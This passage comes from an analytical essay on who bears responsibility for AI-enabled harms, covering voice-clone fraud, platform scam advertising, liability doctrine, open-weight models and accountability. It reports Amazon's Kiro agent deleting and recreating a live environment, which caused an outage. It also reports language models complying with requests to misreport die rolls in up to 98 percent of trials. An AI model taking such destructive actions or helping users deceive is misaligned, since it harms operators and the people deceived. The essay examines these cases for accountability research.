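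These figures are probably too low, because victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it, and the most convincing fakes go unnoticed. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Some uses are invisible to victims, such as writing personalised phishing messages. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) cites research in which AI cut the cost of such a message from $4.60 to 12 cents.

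The $893 million may also include losses that would have occurred without AI, since a complaint can mention AI even if the fraud would have worked without it. Callers posing as grandsons deceived people long before voice cloning existed. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the losses that AI caused.

### Who could have stopped it

Suppose the fraudster takes thirty seconds of the young man's speech from a public video. He uploads it to a voice-cloning service, which runs a speech model from another company, and types a script about a car accident. He sends the generated recording to the grandmother through a messaging platform. She transfers $5,000 to an account at a second bank, and an accomplice empties it within the hour.

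| Company | What it could do | What that would cost | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker (developer) | Watermark the audio; license the model only to services that check consent | Little per recording, some lost customers | That some fraud will happen, but not where |
| Voice service (deployer) | Make the speaker record a consent statement; block common scam scripts | Some delay for honest customers | The voice sample, the script and the account |
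| Platform | Act on users' reports; check the identity of advertisers | Staff and lost advertising | Patterns across many accounts |
| Her bank | Question or delay the payment | Delays to honest payments | Her habits and the payee, but not the recording |
| Receiving bank | Check new accounts; freeze suspicious money | Some honest customers temporarily lose access | How new the account is and how fast money leaves it |

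The voice service handles both the stolen voice and the scammer's script before anyone has lost money. The victim's bank has one of the last chances to stop the fraud, but by then the victim believes the story. Brookman quotes a New Yorker who went to the bank for $5,000 after a call from a "grandson". The teller said it was a scam, but the customer didn't believe her because they had recognised the grandson's voice.

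### Consent checks in voice-cloning products

Consumer Reports tested how hard it is to clone someone's voice without permission by trying to copy a colleague's voice from publicly available audio with six free or cheap products. Four companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only required the researchers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got round that by playing the audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement, which is difficult to fake without a clone from another service.

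The test shows that a better check was feasible in 2025, because a competitor was already selling a product that had one. Six products are a small sample, though, and the test didn't measure how many fraudsters use any of them.

Speechify later began showing users a script to read aloud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the FTC and state attorneys general, alleges that the software never checks whether users have read it. The complainants say they could also skip the script by uploading a file. They then had cloned and ready-made voices recite known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail. If the advocacy group's allegations are right, the script counts against Speechify more than having no script would, since it suggests that somebody there had thought about the risk.

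### Meta's income from scam advertisements

Many frauds reach their victims as advertisements, sometimes with a celebrity's cloned face and voice. In late 2025 Reuters published a series on internal Meta documents about such advertising, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints much of it. Meta's staff had projected that about 10 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. (The figures cover fraud of every kind, with or without AI.)

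Meta carries these advertisements and also deploys the software that selects who sees them. Because the software selects advertisements based on people's interests, anyone who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. Meta also set the threshold for banning an advertiser at a 95 percent probability of fraud, as estimated by its own systems, and charged suspects below that level higher prices.

If banning were the only option, a 95 percent threshold would suit a company that considers losing one honest advertiser as bad as keeping 19 fraudulent ones (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). People who lose their savings to fraud would presumably prefer a lower threshold.

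A later article in the series, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, describes an alternative in which Meta would check the identity of every advertiser. Its staff thought they could introduce these checks in any country within six weeks, and estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of revenue. The company decided to introduce them only where the law required it. Taiwan required them, and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. In Meta's tests, the checks reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 percent in the places that required them, but its software then showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries.

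Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10 percent estimate was too high because it included many legitimate advertisements. It said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that it had introduced the higher prices to deter fraudsters. Leaked documents can mislead, and Meta may well have improved, but its staff had measured the problem and tested a remedy. It therefore had more of the control and knowledge that premise 3 requires than did most companies whose products criminals misuse.

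### When the law holds someone liable for another person's crime

Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as an *intervening act* that relieved anyone whose earlier carelessness had contributed to the victim's loss of liability. They now make a large exception when the earlier conduct was careless because of the risk of that very crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an intruder's assault on a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline.

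The exception depends on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected harm of this kind. Voice-cloning companies can hardly deny that they could have expected fraud. As Brookman notes, newspapers reported in 2019 that thieves had used a cloned voice to take $240,000 from a British energy company, and in March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned the public about scammers who clone relatives' voices.

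To win a lawsuit, the grandmother must show both that the misuse was foreseeable and that the company owed her a duty of care. Unlike a landlord, who has a relationship with the tenant, a voice service has no relationship with a stranger whom its customer defrauds. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss, which is usually the only loss that fraud victims suffer.

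A victim could instead accuse the company of *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. The Supreme Court made this hard to prove in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group had used their sites to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew generally that terrorists used their sites, but they had treated those users like any others and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The justices weighed knowledge and help together, so a defendant who gave little help would need to have known a great deal to be liable.

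In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning to gun makers. It unanimously threw out Mexico's claim that the companies had aided traffickers by continuing to supply dealers who sold to them.

A voice service that sells to all comers is therefore fairly safe, unless it keeps serving a particular account after learning that the account's owner is running a scam. This gives companies an awkward incentive. One that keeps few records and ignores complaints will know less about its customers, and will be harder to sue, than one that investigates. (Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but victims have to prove that it was deliberate.)

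Unlike Twitter, Meta can't say that it treated suspected fraudsters like everyone else, because it singled them out for higher prices. But a judge might accept that the higher prices were meant to deter them, and a victim would still have to connect Meta's conduct to the fraud that harmed her. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud, which Meta denies.

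Regulators can more easily hold a company responsible when it has broken a specific duty. In 2024 a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in automated calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million because it had not properly verified the caller's identity. The commission did not need to prove that Lingo knew about the plan.

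### The Rytr order

The FTC can also act against companies that give others the means to deceive. Its best-known attempt to do so against a maker of generative AI concerned Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature that turned a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, including particulars the user had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to write fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and in December, over the dissent of two Republican commissioners, the FTC issued an order that banned the company from offering any service for writing reviews.

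One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House told the FTC to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December the agency cancelled this one. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

- The supplier provides the deceptive material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
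- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive people.

The agency now found that its complaint had described none of these. Rytr's customers could use the feature to draft an honest review and then edit it, and the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake one. Ferguson had argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers.

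The agency was right that the complaint had a gap. It should have been able to find at least one posted fake review before banning a product. But the comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write. Rytr's records showed accounts producing more reviews than almost any honest customer would need. The FTC could have required Rytr to limit reviews per account, or to question its heaviest users, and left the feature available to everyone else. Consumer Reports had supported the ban because it saw no reasonable use for the feature except fraud.

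No judge ruled on either version, since Rytr consented both to the ban and to its cancellation.

Voice cloning is not inherently deceptive, since it has lawful uses such as dubbing films and correcting recordings. A voice service's responsibility for fraud will usually depend on what it had reason to know. If one account clones the voices of twelve strangers and uses each to plead for bail money, the service has reason to know about the fraud because all the evidence is on its own computers.

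### Would toolmakers have to answer for every crime?

There is a serious objection to holding AI companies responsible for fraud committed with their tools. Criminals also use pencils, kitchen knives, telephones and spreadsheets, and if suppliers had to pay for whatever strangers did with their goods, few could afford to sell anything. Supporters of holding AI companies responsible can avoid this result by blaming a company only for leaving out a precaution that was worth taking.

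Suppose a voice service makes 100,000 clones a month, and customers use 500 of them in frauds that cost the victims $1,000 each. If the service requires a recorded consent statement, which takes thirty seconds, the 99,500 honest customers spend about 830 hours in total, worth about $25,000 at $30 an hour. If the check stops half the frauds, it saves victims $250,000, ten times what it costs. A pencil maker has no precaution that would prevent nearly as much harm relative to its cost, so it isn't responsible when a criminal misuses a pencil.

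The result changes if fraudsters can go elsewhere. If nine out of ten of those the check stops move to a competitor, it prevents 25 frauds instead of 250 and barely breaks even. A company could then truthfully say that its own check would achieve little, but so could every other company, which is a good reason to require the check of all of them by law. Meta's experience in Taiwan followed the same pattern, except that the fraud moved to other countries rather than to other companies.

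Even a sensible check can hurt honest users. A person who has lost her voice to disease may want to recreate it from old recordings, but she can't read a consent statement aloud. A service could approve such cases by hand, at some cost, but not if the law allowed no exceptions.

### Making banks and platforms pay

Legislators can also assign a loss to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, regardless of who is to blame. Lawyers call that party the *cheapest cost avoider*. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

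Britain has tried something similar for *authorised push payment* scams, in which the victim makes the transfer. As Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims since October 2024, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to care who opens its accounts. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The scheme would not have covered Arup, because it protects only consumers, very small businesses and charities.

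In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms refused to repay customers for being too careless in only 3 percent of claims.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the scheme, and the consultancy's *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* puts the fall in losses at about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. After subtracting the firms' extra costs, the consultancy estimated a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The evaluation found no evidence of a significant problem with customers taking less care because they could expect a refund, a concern critics had raised, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement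 policy* (2026).

These results are encouraging but cover only the first year. The regulator also points out that the firms with the most fraud improved the most, and takes this as a sign that the incentives work. That is plausible, but firms with unusually bad figures one year often do better the next without any change in policy.

The British scheme fits premise 1 well, since it responds directly to a documented harm. It fits the argument's conclusion less well, because the bank has to pay even if it did nothing wrong, and it neither developed nor deployed the voice clone. The platform pays nothing under the scheme, although a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment-scam losses in 2023.

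European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 on rules that will make a platform liable to banks that refunded fraud victims if the platform left fraudulent financial content online after someone reported it, according to PYMNTS. Banks must fully refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as their bank, provided the customers report the fraud to the bank and the police.

The scammer cloned the voice of the grandmother's grandson rather than impersonating her bank, so she would need another route to hold her bank liable. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) describes rules that make banks liable for other authorised payment scams if they lacked adequate measures against fraud. It gives the rules' expected start date as about 21 months after their official publication.

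The requirement that someone first report the content is a weak point. A scam advertisement may do most of its damage before anyone complains, and a platform could still wait for a report even when its own software estimates a 90 percent chance that the advertiser is a fraudster. Broader liability would change Meta's financial incentives. According to Carrier Management, one internal analysis found that Meta could have to pay up to $9.3 billion if it were made to cover users' scam losses in Europe and Britain. That is nearly as much as the highest estimate for checking every advertiser in the world, which is 4.8 percent of revenue, or about $10 billion based on 2024 revenue.

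### Open-weight models

The discussion so far applies to a voice service that can see its customers and turn them away. The maker of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it privately. The maker then can't see who uses the model, block a fraudster or recall the copies.

In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a short sample. In early September it removed the code, saying people had used the model in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. Others had already copied the code, and their copies stayed online. Safeguards in the published software don't solve the problem of misuse either, because a user who controls the software can remove them.

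Open models also weaken the checks at commercial services. The best consent check in the Consumer Reports test could be beaten with a voice clone made using another tool, and a fraudster can make that clone at home with an open model.

After release, then, the developer has neither the control nor the knowledge that premise 3 requires, but it had both when it decided to publish. Supporters of the argument can hold it responsible for that decision. They can ask whether it tested what criminals could do with the model and whether it could have published a version that was worse at copying real people. OpenAI was more cautious in March 2024, when it announced a model that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio but gave only a few partners access.

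A developer can argue that criminals already had similar models, so one more made little difference. This defence is stronger for the tenth comparable release than for the first, and investigators could check it by comparing the new model with those available when it was released. Open release also lets researchers study the model and lets people process private recordings without sending them to a company. Anyone judging the decision to release a model openly has to weigh these benefits against frauds that are hard to trace to any particular model. Even after the Arup theft, the police did not publicly name the software used to make the fakes.

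Rules for banks work better because they apply no matter which model generated the voice. They are less effective when the money leaves the banking system. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded, and the British scheme covers only transfers between UK accounts.

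## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. The manufacturer had removed the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software instead. That software had an error that appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. Operators saw cryptic error messages so often that they got used to pressing a key and carrying on. When hospitals first complained, the manufacturer told them its machine could not have caused an overdose.

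Nobody meant to hurt those patients, so unlike in a fraud, there is no criminal to blame. Premise 3, that the people behind a harmful system had enough control and knowledge to answer for it, is hard to apply to such a case because one employee could write the faulty code and another could remove the locks without either knowing what the other had done.

### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials, who often share in a policy without any one of them seeming answerable for it. He preferred to ask of each person separately whether they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have had no real say, and blaming the whole organisation, which treats the clerk who objected in the same way as the manager who overruled him.

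His questions closely match the two conditions in premise 3, and they can often be answered. Hospitals began reporting Therac-25 injuries in 1985, and the last overdose happened in January 1987. Whatever the programmer knew, the managers who received those reports had both knowledge and control for much of that time. Asking about each person also protects individuals. *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education, points out that when a group is at fault, looking for a single culprit can obscure serious problems and make someone a scapegoat.

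In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, using the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as an example. They are "many hands" (responsibility spread across many people), treating bugs as normal, blaming the computer, and disclaiming liability in a licence. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she and three colleagues published in 2022, applies all four to machine learning.

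Machine learning makes it easier to treat errors as normal. A programmer can find and correct a wrong line of code. But a model can be wrong 5 percent of the time without any particular line being at fault, so its developer can call each mistake statistically normal. It is more useful to ask whether anyone should have used a model with that error rate for that job.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a model's behaviour reflects the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted its guiding principles. In most institutions a colleague can catch one person's mistake, but a model merges all these contributions into one set of numbers, so a badly written instruction to the people ranking answers can affect every copy at once. Singhal wants to trace responsibility back through all the contributors. That is useful for finding causes, but a contractor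 who ranked answers for an hourly wage had little control over the product and probably no idea where it would end up. The company that wrote the ranking instructions had more control and a better idea of where the product would be used.

Nissenbaum and her colleagues also propose a partial solution, in which the person who must explain a harm need not have caused it. Society can give that duty to a company director or a government buyer because of their position, their ability to explain or their money. An injured patient then has someone to question before anybody has worked out who was to blame.

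### Two ways to move blame

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had not designed that system to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

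The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame when a system she barely controls fails, which protects the system and its maker. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because she could probably have braked if she had been watching the road. But the company designed a job that required her to watch the road for hours while a computer drove, and it could expect her attention to lapse.

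An essay published on AIhub adds that operators prevent most failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, and that the AI then gets credit for being reliable.

Organisations can also shift blame onto their software, which the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call *agency laundering*. An organisation does this when it uses a system to carry out its own decision, then points to the system when people demand an explanation. For example, a bank launders its agency if its managers set a cut-off that they know will exclude most seasonal workers, then tell rejected applicants that "the algorithm decided". The bank could use the same software without laundering its agency if it told applicants "your score was 540, our managers require 600, and here is how to appeal", because they would then know whose decision to challenge.

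Singhal describes machines absorbing blame, the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, and gives the phrase "gone rogue" as an example. Like "the system acted autonomously", it leaves out the people who gave the model its task and permissions.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells an AI coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to examine their cloud spending.

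Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

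Amazon blamed a person and denied that the software's autonomy was the problem, which is the reverse of agency laundering. This looks more like a moral crumple zone, because Amazon sells Kiro and has a commercial reason to protect its reputation. But the engineers had some control. The Financial Times reports that they did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon's statement is vague about who made the error. "User error" suggests the engineer who ran Kiro, but somebody else may have set up the access controls. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions. If that was company practice, much of the mistake was the company's. Amazon's remedy also suggests this, because it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a rule that no single engineer could have imposed.

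Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The permissions would have let a human delete the environment too, but it doesn't follow that a human would have done so. The permissions made the deletion possible and Kiro carried it out, so "user error, not AI error" is a false choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but to show that they aren't, it would have to compare similar changes made with and without AI tools.

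There is little evidence about whether Amazon could have foreseen the outages, but what there is suggests that it could. One senior AWS employee, speaking anonymously after the event, told the Financial Times that they were "small but entirely foreseeable". Even the number of outages is disputed. The newspaper described two, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Still, Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, and a company that pushes its staff to use a tool has a stronger duty to ask what the tool might do with their permissions.

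A later case at Amazon involved even more parties. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same statement, Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's reliance on the tool's advice.

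Whoever left the wiki out of date contributed to that incident, as did the people who connected the AI tool to it and the engineer who trusted the answer. But Amazon also conceded in its statement that its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". This is a fairer description than the one Amazon gave of the Kiro outage, because here the company admits that it can limit the damage from one employee's mistake.

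In December, Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the user's employer, so it made little difference to customers which role was at fault. If another company had been running Kiro, Amazon would have shifted responsibility to that company by calling the incident "user error".

### Should users take the blame?

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that public debate already blames individual users too much. Newspapers report how much energy each chatbot query consumes, and AI companies warn users in small print to check the answers. Yet these companies design chatbots that sound confident and suggest another question after every reply. In one study the paper cites, AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. Telling users to check everything doesn't remove those errors,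 and it leaves the people who know least about the system to find them.

They also argue that scolding individuals leaves less public attention for regulation. Their evidence comes from debates about climate change and may not apply to AI. A scandal about one careless user can also draw attention to a bad product. They are more convincing about companion apps, where a company can warn teenagers that a chatbot isn't a real person instead of keeping them off the app. The warning costs less than age verification but probably protects fewer children.

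Maitra and colleagues accept that some users are responsible, such as lawyers who cite cases that an AI invented. A lawyer has professional training, a duty to the court and an easy way to look up a case, while a teenager talking to a companion app has none of these.

But some users want an AI tool to do something wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how a tool's design affects people's willingness to cheat. In their first experiment, 597 Americans each watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, whether or not the report was true. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

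Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, through one of three interfaces.

| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | about 95% |
| Program: the participant wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| Program: the participant picked one of three sets of example reports to train it on | about 50% |
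| Program: the participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same result among those who delegated. The dial lets participants ask for profit and have the program produce the lie, which they would have to spell out themselves to cheat with a written rule.

Participants were about 60 percentage points less likely to be honest when they had a dial instead of written rules, so the interface's designer had a large influence. Users also had an influence, since anyone with a dial could set it to accuracy, and about 15 percent did. A company that offers such a dial and a customer who sets it to profit therefore share responsibility for the resulting dishonesty.

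(The 15 percent needs some care. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14 percent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern with different labels on the dial, and when they measured how far reports exceeded the rolls. Even so, some participants may have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating.)

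Developers can also influence what happens after a dishonest request. In a later experiment, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the instructions were for a human or a machine. When asked to cheat fully, the humans mostly refused, although refusing lost them money. The language models mostly complied, with Llama 3.3 doing so 79 percent of the time and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 percent. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, reduced cheating far more reliably than a general reminder about honesty. Whoever adds such a ban has to know the task in advance. The deployer of a tax-filing service does, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't.

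### What experts expect and what companies disclose

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. On a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most of them. People affected by AI systems were among the most vulnerable groups but mostly received responsibility ratings of 2 to 3.

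These responsibility ratings combine the obligation to address a risk, the capability to do so, and causal influence over it, so a regulator, for example, can score highly without having harmed anyone. The study describes users' responsibility as "at most 'moderate'" in the results but "moderate to high" in the discussion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that more data would not settle most disagreements about responsibility, because these disagreements are about values. Their panel may also have been unusually worried about AI, since some members put themselves forward.

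The study is still evidence against holding the developer responsible for everything. *Unmitigated?*, the follow-up by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports an average rating of 4.3 for deployers on discrimination, which fits the hospital and hiring cases. According to the Delphi study, however, responsibility spread over many actors can turn into an "accountability sink", in which nobody holds it. Its proposed solution is to leave the main responsibility with developers and governments and treat everyone else's precautions as additional protection.

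The follow-up compared these expectations with public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 reported taking some measures against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure was for. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies that experts consider most responsible are doing the most. Those companies also did not mention the risks in question more often than other companies did. Among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew it up.

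Public acknowledgement of a risk matters for premise 3 because it is evidence of knowledge. A company that acknowledges the risk of discriminatory AI in its annual report can't easily say later that nobody could have expected it. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a legal reason not to disclose such risks. Of the top 100 companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. Regulators could remove the advantage of not disclosing by requiring every large company to report on the same basic list of risks.

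### Four criteria

Suppose a farmer stores fruit worth $100,000 in a refrigerated warehouse. The warehouse company uses an AI system from a software firm to control the cooling. One weekend a sensor breaks, and the system treats the missing reading as zero degrees and switches the cooling off. The company has turned off the system's phone alerts because there were too many false alarms. A guard is on duty but has no access to the controls. By Monday the fruit has rotted.

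*Control* is the ability to change the outcome. The software firm decided how the system handles a missing reading, and the warehouse decided to turn off the alerts. The guard could do almost nothing, so blaming him would make him a "moral crumple zone", the term for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

*Knowledge* includes what someone could have found out with reasonable effort. If two other customers had reported the same fault, the software firm knew more about it than the warehouse did. The warehouse, however, knew that nobody would receive an alert at the weekend.

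Both companies also gained from taking the risk. The firm sold the system sooner by testing it less, and the warehouse saved the wages of a night technician. *Benefit* is a reason to make a company pay for damage that its savings helped to cause, but it doesn't prove fault, since every business gains from its products.

Judged by the *cost of prevention*, the software firm bears most of the responsibility, because it could have fixed the fault for all its customers with one update. But the warehouse could have bought a cheap thermometer with its own alarm. The companies could have taken both precautions, so a court shouldn't excuse either company because the other was also careless.

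Control and knowledge bear directly on blame, as premise 3 says. Benefit and cost are better reasons for deciding who should pay. The four can disagree, and no formula turns them into percentages. A court that has to choose a figure makes a judgment, as the Los Angeles jury did when it divided responsibility between Meta and YouTube 70 to 30. (If nobody could have known about the fault or prevented it at a reasonable cost, there is no fault to divide, which is a harder problem.)

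### When one of them cannot pay

Say a court holds the software firm 60 percent responsible and the warehouse 40 percent, and the warehouse company is bankrupt with nothing left.

Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the farmer collects $60,000 from the software firm and loses the $40,000 that the warehouse can't pay. Under *joint and several liability*, the farmer can demand the whole loss from either defendant, so she collects $100,000 from the software firm. The firm may then claim $40,000 from the warehouse, but that claim is worthless. The choice of rule determines whether the victim or the other wrongdoer bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay.

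The software firm can object that it is paying for somebody else's carelessness. The objection is stronger when a defendant is 5 percent responsible and is the only one with money. Many American states have compromised. California, for example, applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but not to pain and suffering. In New Jersey, a victim can generally collect the full amount only from a defendant who is at least 60 percent responsible, so in this example one percentage point would determine whether the farmer gets the last $40,000.

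But the farmer did nothing wrong and had no say in whom the software firm sold to, whereas the firm chose its customer and could have asked for proof of insurance. Joint and several liability therefore seems fairer for harms that occur only when both the developer and the deployer are careless, at least when the developer's share is large.

Paying the full amount doesn't make the firm entirely to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cautions that thinking only about who must compensate leaves out other useful parts of responsibility, including the duty to answer for what one did. Besides compensation, the farmer may want an explanation of why nobody noticed the sensor.

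Suppose the contract between the two companies contains an *indemnity clause*, in which the warehouse promises to repay whatever the software firm has to pay for its 60 percent share. The farmer never signed the contract, so she can still sue the software firm, which can then recover the money from the warehouse. An employer that buys hiring software, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, could face the same kind of clause.

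| Rule | Warehouse | Farmer receives | Software firm's final cost, no clause | Software firm's final cost, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Can pay | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Several | Bankrupt | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several | Can pay | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several | Bankrupt | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If the warehouse can pay, the clause moves the entire loss to it, including the part that the court blamed on the software firm. This can be a fair bargain between two large companies, where the customer accepts more risk for a lower price. A small customer that clicks "I agree" on standard terms probably hasn't bargained over anything, and it can't inspect or repair the code whose failures it has agreed to pay for. The clause also gives the software firm, which can inspect and repair the code, less reason to do so.

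The clause can also cost the farmer money, even though she never saw the contract. Suppose the warehouse still has $50,000, has no other debts, and liability is several. Without the clause, the farmer recovers her full loss, collecting $60,000 from the software firm and $40,000 from the warehouse. With it, the software firm pays her $60,000 and then claims that sum back from the warehouse, which now owes $100,000 to two creditors. If they share its $50,000 in proportion to their claims, the farmer receives $20,000 from the warehouse instead of $40,000, and ends up with $80,000 in total.

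## Harm that no person intended or foresaw

In the warehouse example, both companies had been careless, so a court could divide the fault between them. But an AI system can do harm that nobody wanted and that, apparently, nobody could have predicted. Such cases raise the most serious objection to premise 3, because the people who built and ran the system may have lacked the control and knowledge they are assumed to have in that premise.

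### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in 2004. His argument, which Krook (2026) summarises in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know how it will behave.
2. The makers of ordinary machines meet this condition. If a lift falls because its cable was too thin, the manufacturer chose the cable.
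3. A learning system works out its behaviour from experience, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it does.
4. For some of the things such a system does, therefore, nobody meets the condition.

Society can then either ban these machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

Matthias also needs premise 4, since a machine that could answer for itself would fill the gap. Supporters of the argument from present-day harm already accept that machines can't do this, so they must dispute another step.

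In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Neither the programmers nor the officer who launched it chose that target, and the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make mistakes. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

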